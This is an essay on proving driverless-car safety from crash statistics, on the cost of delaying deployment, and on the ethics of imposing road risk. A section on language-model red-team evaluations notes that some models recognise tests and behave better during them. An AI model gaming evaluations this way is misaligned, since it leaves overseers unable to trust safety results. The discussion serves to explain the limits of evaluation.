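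The method relies on the researchers' judgement about which Waymo crashes were reportable, but they would have had to reject about 140 reportable crashes by mistake to reverse the result, because human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same 50 million miles. The method probably errs in the other direction too, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would.

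*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It uses regional mileage figures, which give a less precise match than Waymo's weighting by district. Any freeway miles in those figures would make Waymo look worse by comparison, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The main comparison ignores fault, as Waymo's does, but the researchers also recorded which vehicle struck the other. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

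Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely between cities. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, though it had only begun limited service there in 2024 and the sample was small. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, and reporting habits matter most for minor crashes. If people in San Francisco seldom call the police about a dented bumper, the recorded human crash rate there is too low and Waymo looks worse than it should. Across all the cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. That agreement matters more than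 the gap in San Francisco, although both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

### What can be said about deaths

The Texas lawyer's review *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026. The first was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then struck the rider.

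The third death happened in Dallas in August 2026. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had already slowed to about 5 miles an hour. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of the three deaths.

By the end of that August, Waymo had probably driven a little over 300 million miles, so the raw rate is about one death per 100 million miles, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.9. The American average was about 1.2 in 2024, so Waymo's cars might be involved in over 80% fewer deaths per mile than average, or more than twice as many.

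The national average isn't a fair comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths differently. It divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo's raw rate counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo but only Waymo's miles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, the national method gives one death per 200 miles and the Waymo method gives one per 100. All three deaths involved another vehicle, so the raw rate makes Waymo look worse than it should.

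Waymo publishes no separate fatality rate and says it has driven too few miles for a significant result. With three deaths instead of none, it would need about 650 million miles to show, at the same 95% standard, a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. It would have to drive nearly 350 million more miles without a fourth death, which would take more than a year and a half at its June 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week. A fourth death would raise the requirement to about 760 million miles. In November, a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

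The large fall in serious injuries is some reason to expect fewer deaths too, since most of what prevents one prevents the other. But two of the three deaths came before the end of June 2026, presumably in two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's comparison. If so, the share of serious crashes that were fatal is far higher for Waymo than for human drivers. With numbers this small, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

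### Operators that publish less

Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that releases its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former rival, and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either without mileage data. American law requires the companies to report crashes but not miles.

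Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, discloses even less. Understanding AI found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Tesla also blacks out most of the important information in its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened, so outsiders can't judge how serious the crashes were or what caused them.

How strongly Tesla's seven months without an injury support its safety depends on how many miles its cars drove, and that number is missing. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a million miles without an injury would be good evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than people. If they drove only 100,000 miles, human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of an injury crash over the same distance, and cars no safer than human drivers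 would probably have had a clean record too. The count also includes cars with a safety driver on board, who would deserve part of the credit for a clean record.

This doesn't show that Tesla's cars are dangerous, but a regulator who wants proof of safety before allowing a larger fleet can't treat the absence of reported injuries as proof. The regulator could easily make the mileage a condition of the licence. Another reason IIHS wants better federal data is that its researchers had to read crash reports one by one, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

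### New software and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. Waymo changes its software and hardware, and its comparison pools every version. Suppose a new release is only as safe as human drivers and covers 10 million miles before anyone notices. It would cause about two serious crashes. The pooled total would then be 5 crashes where humans would have had about 60. That is still a 92% reduction, so the total would barely reveal the problem with the new release.

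Restarting the count with each release avoids this but discards most of the evidence. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate. At 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet could do that in under a month. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year, and another release would probably come out before then. A large operator can therefore check each release for serious injuries but hardly ever for deaths, and only after the public has been exposed to it.

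Waymo answers that miles driven on earlier software also test its process for approving new software. That is reasonable, but each release, not each mile, then counts as a trial. If a company has made 30 releases and none was dangerous, the rule of three can only put the chance of a dangerous release below 1 in 10, however many miles the cars have driven.

The same problem arises with correlated failures. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese operator Apollo Go appeared to shut down all over Wuhan at once, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had by then announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but those miles were not independent tests of whether the whole fleet would stop.

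Waymo's recent record is encouraging. Waymo had counted about 171 million miles by December 2025, and its update for the following six months added about 100 million. The reported reductions imply a cumulative total of 3 serious crashes at both dates, so none in the added miles, where human drivers would have had about 20. Some recent crashes may be missing, however, because Waymo leaves a case unclassified until it gets the police report.

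Evidence from one city only partly carries over to the next. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's results from 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes and Waymo had none. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none either. Waymo also had 86% fewer injury crashes, a statistically significant difference, so the early evidence is good for minor injuries but weak for serious ones. Good results in four other cities make the Atlanta results more believable, but they would be much less useful for judging Waymo's safety in a city with heavy snow.

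### Clean tests of language models

Similar arithmetic applies to testing whether a language model will produce something dangerous. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule of three shows only that it fails on less than about one in 174 such prompts. For a chatbot that received a million similar requests a day, that would still allow more than 5,000 daily failures.

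Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many clean results would justify a release if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The developer should then release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Kaur assumed that the developer initially considers it equally likely that the model is unsafe, doing harm at a rate p, or acceptable, doing harm at half that rate.

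If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer with probability p and an acceptable model does so with probability p/2, the acceptable model is slightly more likely to give a harmless answer. Each harmless answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), or about 1 − p/2. The developer needs about 9.2/p harmless answers, with no harmful ones, to reduce those odds a hundredfold.

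| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean results needed | By the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | about 30,000 |

Kaur's figures are about three times as high as those from the rule of three, partly because the developer wants greater certainty and partly because the acceptable model isn't perfect either. The figures also depend on the starting odds. A developer who already thinks the model is ten times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe needs only half as many clean results. That might be fair for a minor update to a well-tested model, but a developer eager to release could also meet the requirement by starting with optimistic odds.

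The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to test for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. Even 2,100 may overstate the evidence, because test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If prompts come in groups of 25 versions and the answers within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, then 915 prompts provide about as much evidence as 270 independent ones.

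Skilled attackers can do better than a long list. If a team's campaign would break an unsafe model nine times in ten but an acceptable one only once in ten, each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable by nine, and three failures would satisfy the hundred-to-one standard. To know those success rates, the developer has to try the same attack on a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the result of such a check. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the earlier answers.

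Testers can run many prompts before release without harming anyone, so sample size is a smaller obstacle for language models than for cars. It is harder to make the test resemble real use. Waymo's miles come from real journeys among real pedestrians, whereas a list of harmful prompts may look little like what users type. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attackers might write prompts more like the test ones, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of their messages to check against. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, and collecting more clean results does not correct for that.

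## What waiting costs: deploying early so that later versions are safer

Proving that a self-driving car rarely kills people takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and human drivers keep causing fatal crashes while its makers collect the evidence. More than 39,000 Americans die in crashes in a year, according to *AI vs. Human Drivers*. If self-driving cars would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean more than 300 additional deaths.

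### The RAND model

The best-known estimate of this cost comes from RAND, an American research institute. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that calculates how many people would die on the roads each year with automated cars and without them. The user has to supply the assumptions:

- how fast travel would grow without automated cars, and how much extra travel the cars would cause
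- how much safer human drivers will become
- when automated cars arrive and how quickly people adopt them
- how safe the cars are at first, and how fast they improve
- whether makers can upgrade cars they have already sold

The calculation itself is short. Let M be the miles people travel in a year, s the share of those miles in automated cars, h the deaths per mile with human drivers, and a the deaths per mile with automated ones. Then

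deaths in the year = M × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Suppose 40,000 people would die in a year if humans did all the driving. If automated cars are 90% safer and cover 30% of the miles, human drivers cause 28,000 deaths and automated cars cause 1,200, so automation saves 10,800 lives that year. Growth in travel raises the total miles driven (M), and better human driving lowers the human death rate per mile (h). The death rate per mile for automated cars (a) depends on how upgrades reach them. If makers can update every car remotely, the whole fleet is as safe as the newest model. Otherwise, a is an average that includes the older cars.

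RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of travel. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are 90% safer. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of travel after 30 years. By 2070, the early release has saved about 1.1 million lives and the late release 580,000.

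The researchers also ran the model on 500 sets of assumptions. Early release saved more lives in the short term under most of them, and in the long term under all of them. The full report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing cars when they were 10%, 75% and 90% safer than human drivers. In many cases, releasing them at 10% saved over half a million more lives than waiting for the stricter thresholds, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Waiting came close to matching early release only if cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, which the researchers considered implausible.

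A rough version of the model shows where the saved lives come from. In this version, deaths without automation stay at 40,000 a year, and adoption grows linearly, reaching 80% of travel 40 years after a release in 2020 or 30 years after a later release.

| Release | Safety compared with human drivers | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| 2035 | 90% safer from the start | 576,000 |
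| 2040 | 90% safer from the start | 432,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer, with no later improvement | 96,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because they leave out growth in travel, but early release still saves about twice as many lives as waiting until 2040. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most are saved later, because people have had 15 or 20 more years to adopt the cars.

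The 2035 row assumes that makers can perfect the cars without any public use. Waiting still leads to 264,000 more deaths than release in 2020, because adoption starts 15 years later. The case for releasing a slightly safer car therefore depends on slow adoption rather than on what its makers learn from public use. If the perfected cars could take over 30% of travel as soon as they went on sale in 2035, waiting would lead to only the 57,000 additional deaths.

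The last row shows that releasing a car early can also be a mistake if the car never improves. Such a car, on sale from 2020, would have to be 45% safer than human drivers to save as many lives as a nearly perfect one released in 2040. Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* points out that extra travel can also cancel out a small safety advantage.

Kalra thought the right threshold for regulators to approve cars was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a crash could turn the public against the technology and stop its development. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted in Mozes (2017), *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, called the analysis "deeply speculative", because there was no agreed way to measure the safety of automated cars or compare them with human drivers.

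RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said neither the spouse nor the companies had influenced the report. Anyone can check the arithmetic by putting other numbers into the model, so the disclosure matters mainly for the report's judgements about which futures are plausible.

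### Releasing a car that is worse than people

Both scenarios involve cars that are safer than the average driver from their first day on sale. Some people go further and argue that makers should release cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers, because public use will improve them. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017), which is testimony to Congress, describes releasing cars that are safer than average as sensible, but says only that some policymakers might choose to allow more dangerous ones if developers used them to improve safety rapidly.

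The early harm can be small compared with the later benefit. Suppose automated cars are 20% more dangerous than human drivers and cover 2% of American travel. Human drivers would have caused 800 deaths a year over those miles, and the cars would cause 960, adding 160 deaths a year. Suppose a mature fleet will cover half of all travel and be 80% safer than human drivers. It would save 16,000 lives a year, or about 44 a day.

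If early use makes everything happen a day sooner, the country gets one more day with the mature fleet and 44 more people live. In general,

days needed = 365 × extra deaths per year of early use ÷ lives the mature fleet saves per year

With these numbers, each year of early use makes up for its 160 extra deaths if it brings the mature fleet forward by at least 3.65 days.

| Assumptions | Days needed per year of early use |
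|---|---|
| As above | 3.7 |
| Early cars twice as dangerous as people | 18 |
| Early cars twice as dangerous, on 10% of travel | 91 |
| Mature fleet 20 years away, lives discounted at 3% a year | 6.6 |
| Even chance that the mature fleet never arrives | 7.3 |
| Human drivers become twice as safe before the fleet matures | 9.7 |
| The last three together | 35 |

Discounting at 3% a year counts a life saved in 20 years as about 0.55 of a life saved now. Many people reject this because a death in 2046 is as bad for the person who dies as one in 2026. Adjusting for the chance that the promised safety never arrives is harder to object to, because in that case the early deaths don't prevent later ones. Better human driving also reduces the later benefit, because the mature fleet then replaces drivers who would have killed fewer people.

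Even with all three adjustments, each year of early use has to bring the mature fleet forward by only about five weeks. If the fleet would arrive on the same date anyway, the 160 deaths a year bring no benefit, however many lives the fleet later saves. The five weeks must also be in addition to any time the makers could save by learning in safer ways.

### Templeton's case for speed

Brad Templeton, who advised Google's driverless car team in its early years, argued in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* (2018) that early use saves time. He estimated that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 additional American deaths, and thought anyone proposing caution should have to justify it, just as people normally have to justify risk.

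The essay's example is a terrible car that kills someone every million miles, about 80 times as often as a human driver. It would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. The mature version kills one person every 500 million miles. At a trillion miles a year, it would cause 2,000 deaths annually, compared with 12,500 for human drivers. By these figures, deploying the terrible car saves as many lives as it takes if it brings the mature version forward by about three and a half days. The early death toll is low because the car drives so few miles while it is dangerous.

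Templeton does not recommend releasing such a car. He supports safety drivers and says makers should use simulators and test tracks for anything they can learn there as quickly as on the road. He also accepts that if nobody ever makes a car that drives more safely than people, the deaths along the way will have achieved nothing. His main premise is that, at least in the early years, cars improve mostly by driving on public roads, where they meet problems their engineers did not foresee.

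That premise is plausible, but it is a weaker case for early deployment than it seems, because much of the most dangerous learning can happen before a car carries passengers without a safety driver. Templeton suggested that 100,000 miles might make a car fairly competent, with a million more needed for the next improvement and 10 million for the one after that. A hundred cars with trained safety drivers, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would cover all of those miles in about six months. Templeton told a reader who questioned the need for road testing that every serious team considered it essential, but was referring to testing with safety drivers.

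The later improvements need a large fleet because each takes about ten times as many miles as the one before. But by then the cars should already be safer than human drivers, so they can save lives while driving those miles. According to Mozes, Groves said something similar in 2017: nearly perfect cars might be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment, but the industry was confident that existing methods could produce cars safer than the average driver.

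### Koopman and Widen's reply

Koopman and Widen object that the industry asks people to accept more danger now in the hope that the technology will mature. Early release moves risk from future road users to present ones, which raises a moral question as well as a practical one. They also want any estimate of the future benefit to allow for delay and the chance that it never comes. They point to the woman killed by an Uber test car in 2018, far sooner than expected from the death rate for human drivers. One death is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows that early harm does occur.

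In a discussion published as Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, Widen called the reasoning behind early deployment "losses now, gains later" and doubted that engineers could "patch their way to perfection". Widen also warned that a company short of money may not judge fairly whether to deploy early. A firm that needs revenue this year has a reason to believe that releasing its car will teach it a great deal.

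The calculation holds up against most of these objections. A sceptic who thinks the mature fleet has only a one in ten chance of arriving must multiply the original 3.65 days by ten, which is still only about five weeks. The objection is much stronger when it concerns the learning itself, because a company can claim almost any number of days and nobody can check it. We can't observe what would have happened if Waymo had released its cars earlier. A company that wants to expose the public to extra danger should at least be able to say what it expects to learn and why it can't learn it more safely.

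### Safer ways to learn

Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare event thousands of times with small changes and without hurting anyone, but simulated pedestrians do only what programmers thought of or what earlier recordings contain. A closed track has real brakes and real rain, but engineers still have to think up the unexpected events. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper, proposes a formal model of safe driving as another way to guarantee safety. Such a model can help a car keep a safe distance only from pedestrians it has detected.

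Engineers can find some of those failures without a car. Koopman's team added a little visual noise to video and ran a widely used computer vision system on it. The system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. A maker who relied on public use to find this fault might have learned of it after a car killed a road worker. But Koopman also said that such faults are hard to notice because they are so unexpected, and that deployment often produces surprises most testers would never have imagined.

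Cars can also record how other road users behave while a person is driving, as a reader of Templeton's essay pointed out. Engineers can then compare what the software would have done with what the driver did. This reveals many mistakes, but it can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the software had been driving.

Supervised testing removes most of the remaining danger if the company does it properly. Uber did not do it properly before the 2018 death. Its safety driver was not paying attention, and federal investigators found serious failings in the company's safety culture. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, though its engineers could have learned just as much with that system on as a backup. Koopman and colleagues describe simulations of the crash in which the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions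 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Some lessons require cars with nobody at the wheel. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do. A few test cars with safety drivers would probably not have revealed the problem, because it arose when too many cars requested help at once. But nearly two years earlier, Koopman and Widen had listed a large power cut affecting traffic signals among the dangers to robotaxi fleets. They argue that companies could avoid relearning such lessons through accidents by following the industry's own safety standards, which require a systematic search for hazards.

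A small fleet offers most of this experience at far less risk. In 2017, American rules let a manufacturer sell 2,500 cars a year under each safety exemption, and Congress was considering raising the limit to as many as 100,000. Kalra suggested starting with a small number of cars and raising the limit once they had proved safe, much as teenagers start driving with a learner's permit.

A small fleet does far less harm than a large one. If 2,500 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, they cover 125 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths. Robotaxis with a 20% higher death rate would add about one death every three years. If the same kind of car did 2% of American driving, about 65 billion miles a year, it would add 160 deaths every year. The makers would have to learn a great deal more from the larger fleet to justify more than 500 times the harm.

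### What driverless cars have shown since 2017

The early release date in RAND's first scenario was far too optimistic. In 2020, nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision, and the Victoria Transport Policy Institute expects cars that can drive themselves anywhere to appear in the late 2020s at the earliest, with high prices and limited performance at first. Delay leads to more deaths only if a working system is ready for release. No maker had one ready in 2020, so allowing sales that year would have gained nothing.

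Waymo's development also weakens the claim that cars must be dangerous in public before they can be safe. By the beginning of 2020, the company had driven 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers, and more than 10 billion in simulation. It opened its driverless service to the public in one part of Phoenix in October 2020. By October 2023, after only 7.1 million driverless miles, it reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 82% in June 2026, after 271 million miles.

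Waymo's rate of injury crashes relative to human drivers has therefore not visibly fallen, even though its mileage has grown nearly fortyfold. The comparison over time is imperfect because the company has entered new cities and changed its methods, and keeping the rate steady in unfamiliar places may have required a lot of learning. The data on serious injuries add little evidence. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) reports a 91% reduction relative to human drivers, based on Waymo's October 2025 data, and by the following June the reduction was 95%. But there were so few serious crashes that one more or less would have moved the earlier figure by several percentage points.

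Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, or one in every 16,000 miles that Americans travel. It has reached a level of safety on city streets that *The Enemy of Good* did not expect without widespread deployment. Driving in snow and on country roads may require more experience on public roads, but a company could gain it with safety drivers too.

Tesla is the best test of whether mileage alone is enough. By the start of 2025, its customers had driven about 3 billion miles with its supervised driving software, over a hundred times as many as Waymo had driven on public roads before opening its driverless service. Tesla still had no driverless service. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses laser sensors and radar. But if miles were the main obstacle, Tesla should have been well ahead.

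Moving too fast has also set some companies back. Uber suspended its tests after the 2018 death and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Cruise put hundreds of driverless cars into service, then lost its California permit in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Waymo, which Templeton had thought too cautious, was carrying the public in ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

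Waymo might still have got there a few weeks sooner by taking more risks, and a few weeks would be enough to break even. But it got there before the companies that did take more risks, and it used safety drivers and a small fleet. That leaves little reason to release a car while it is still worse than human drivers.

The argument for releasing cars that are already safer is stronger now that such cars exist. If Waymo's advantage in injury crashes also held for deaths, which nobody has yet shown, moving another 1% of American travel into its cars would save about 320 lives a year. Other measures could also save lives. Koopman said in 2021 that automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars would probably save more in the short term. Streetsblog USA's *the false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) criticises supporters for relying on the promise of automation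 to make roads safer and for putting more than $100 billion into it.

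## Whether saving more lives makes it permissible to put particular people at risk

Even if Waymo's cars saved 320 lives a year, they would still kill some people who would have survived with human drivers. D'Alembert had the same worry about inoculation. Two hypothetical cases show where philosophers disagree about whether this is permissible.

Suppose for now that a population consists of one million car occupants and one million pedestrians, with nobody in both groups. In case A, a new kind of car lowers everyone's yearly risk of dying on the road from 10 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000, so yearly deaths fall from 200 to 160. In case B, it lowers the occupants' risk from 10 in 100,000 to 6 but raises the pedestrians' risk from 2 to 3. Yearly deaths fall from 120 to 90, because 40 fewer occupants and 10 more pedestrians die.

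Case B could easily happen. The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Tse Yip Fai warned in a 2023 Irish Examiner column, *Self-driving cars raise issue of AI ethics as well as road safety*, that buyers will want cars that protect the people inside, even at much greater risk to pedestrians. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) quotes a Mercedes-Benz manager who said that if a car can save only one person for certain, it should save the one inside.

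### Counting the deaths

The simplest form of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, favours whichever choice leads to the fewest deaths, so it permits both cases. Case B would be unacceptable only if pedestrians outnumbered occupants by more than four to one, since each occupant gains four times as much safety as each pedestrian loses. The essay *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* says a pure utilitarian would find it easy to choose even cars that killed 100 people to save a million.

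The case for counting lives is strong, because refusing case B means that 30 more people die every year. But the calculation leaves out who gains and who loses. The reference article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians can justify any loss to one person by a large enough gain to another. It also points out that they see no moral difference between taking a risk and imposing it on someone else, though a pedestrian in case B might reasonably see one.

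### Whether the deployer has killed anyone

Many philosophers think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient to save five others. On this view, a company that delays releasing its self-driving cars fails to prevent deaths caused by human drivers, but it causes a death if it releases them and one kills a pedestrian.

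Case A may involve many such deaths that the totals don't show. Suppose the new cars save 120 of the 200 people who would have died but kill 80 people who would have lived. Total deaths still fall to 160.

Whether the company killed those 80 people depends on how they died. If the software failed to detect them, the company is responsible much as a careless driver would be. If a drunk driver swerved into a robotaxi and died, the robotaxi's presence may have changed who died that night, but its maker did not kill the driver. Almost any change to traffic alters who dies, because it changes who is at which junction at which moment. If that counted as killing, it would rule out even ordinary changes such as moving a bus stop.

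Even if the software was at fault in all 80 deaths, case A differs from killing a patient to save five, because the victims' deaths are not the means of saving anyone. Each person's overall risk also falls, since they take on a 4 in 100,000 risk of being killed by a computer and escape a 6 in 100,000 risk of being killed by a human driver. A surgeon offers a patient the same kind of trade, although the surgeon asks first. Pedestrians in case B get no such trade, so someone who takes the distinction seriously would probably forbid case B.

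The distinction is less helpful to a government, because it builds the roads and licenses the human drivers. If it refuses to license something safer, it can't easily claim that it is merely letting those drivers kill people.

### What the company could say to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* does not let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a great loss to one person. An action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it, and people may object only on their own behalf. If we must choose between saving Ann's life and sparing a million people a headache, we should save Ann, because no one's objection to having a headache is as strong as her objection to dying.

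Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a risky action. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an *ex ante* version, in which people object to the risk they face before the outcome is known. In a critical reply, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains this version with Frick's example of a million children who will die of a virus unless doctors vaccinate them. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

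If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone choosing only for the sake of one child would pick the second, whichever child it was. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had. They could not say this to every family if they used a third vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom they could already name. Frick would reject that vaccine, although it leads to the same number of deaths.

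Case A passes easily, since everyone's prospects improve. A theory that rules out adding up benefits seems to permit case B too, although it might be expected to protect the pedestrians. Each pedestrian can object to an extra risk of 1 in 100,000, but each occupant has a stronger objection to keeping the old cars, because that would mean giving up a risk reduction of 4 in 100,000.

An *ex post* contractualist considers the objection of whoever ends up as the victim, even if nobody can yet say who that will be. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains why this view often looks too strict. Debris from aeroplanes will eventually maim somebody on the ground, and that person's objection to losing an arm is stronger than any traveller's objection to missing holidays, so the theory appears to ban flying. It is less restrictive about cars, because people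 die on the roads whichever car we choose. The strongest objection on each side then comes from someone who dies, and Scanlon allows us to break such ties by choosing the option with fewer deaths. Fewer people die with the new cars in both cases, so ex post contractualism also permits deploying them in both.

Rüger's main argument against Frick concerns 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, leaving their occupants slightly but permanently disfigured, an outcome worth 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist saves her. If the boxes are opaque, shooting at the weak box gives each hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed. That prospect is worth 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shooting at the strong boxes. Frick's theory therefore lets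 the villain kill Zeta as long as nobody knows she is in the weak box, and Rüger can't see why that knowledge should matter.

A similar problem could arise with a car that never detects people in high-visibility vests, like the vision system that Koopman's team tested. Until the maker discovers the fault, the risk seems to fall on everybody. Afterward, road workers have a much stronger objection than anyone else, so under the theory makers might seem to benefit from not looking for faults. Frick answers that ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would have cost more than we could reasonably expect anyone to spend. Testing the system on video with added noise is cheap, so a maker who skipped that test would have no excuse. This answer works for most software faults, but it doesn't help Zeta.

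### Hansson's fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Ordinary driving meets this condition for most people, who endanger one another and all benefit from being able to travel. Lundgren (2020) adds in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* that such a right still counts even when other reasons outweigh it.

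Case A meets it too, as long as the benefits are fairly shared. Case B fails it for a pedestrian who never uses a car, since that person faces more danger and gets nothing in return. But most people both walk and ride. Someone who does both would see their total risk fall from 12 to 9 in 100,000, which would make case B acceptable for them. It would still fail for people who can't afford the new cars, or who live on streets that the cars only pass through.

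A 2020 European Commission expert report recommended a stricter rule. As Koopman and Widen describe it, no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. The rule forbids case B even when every individual gains, because pedestrians as a category are worse off.

The disagreements grow if there are ten million pedestrians and still only one million occupants. Deaths in case B then rise from 300 to 360.

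| Standard | Case A | Case B, equal groups | Case B, ten pedestrians per occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Ex post contractualism, with numbers breaking ties | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Hansson's condition, if nobody is in both groups | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| No category of road user worse off | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

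In the last column, ex ante contractualism wrongly permits 60 more deaths a year, because no single pedestrian loses as much as a single occupant gains. Frick recognises this kind of problem in an example where the money needed to rescue a trapped miner could instead make the mine safer and prevent about 20 later deaths. He thinks making the mine safer should come first, and concedes that to explain why, contractualism must be supplemented by a principle about people's overall well-being.

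Hansson's condition protects pedestrians best, but enforcing it strictly in case B would lead to 30 more deaths a year. A maker can often avoid that trade-off. Suppose a version that drove more slowly near pedestrians left their risk at 2 and lowered the occupants' risk to 7. Deaths would fall to 90, as in case B, and nobody's risk would rise. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people may reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. On that principle, even an ex ante contractualist should forbid case B whenever the slower car is possible.

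### Endangering people now to protect people later

Singer and Tse wrote that the lives saved in the long run could be an argument for putting driverless cars on the streets while they are still less safe than the average driver. A consequentialist has to take this argument seriously, because in the earlier example the immature cars added 160 deaths a year and the mature fleet would save 16,000.

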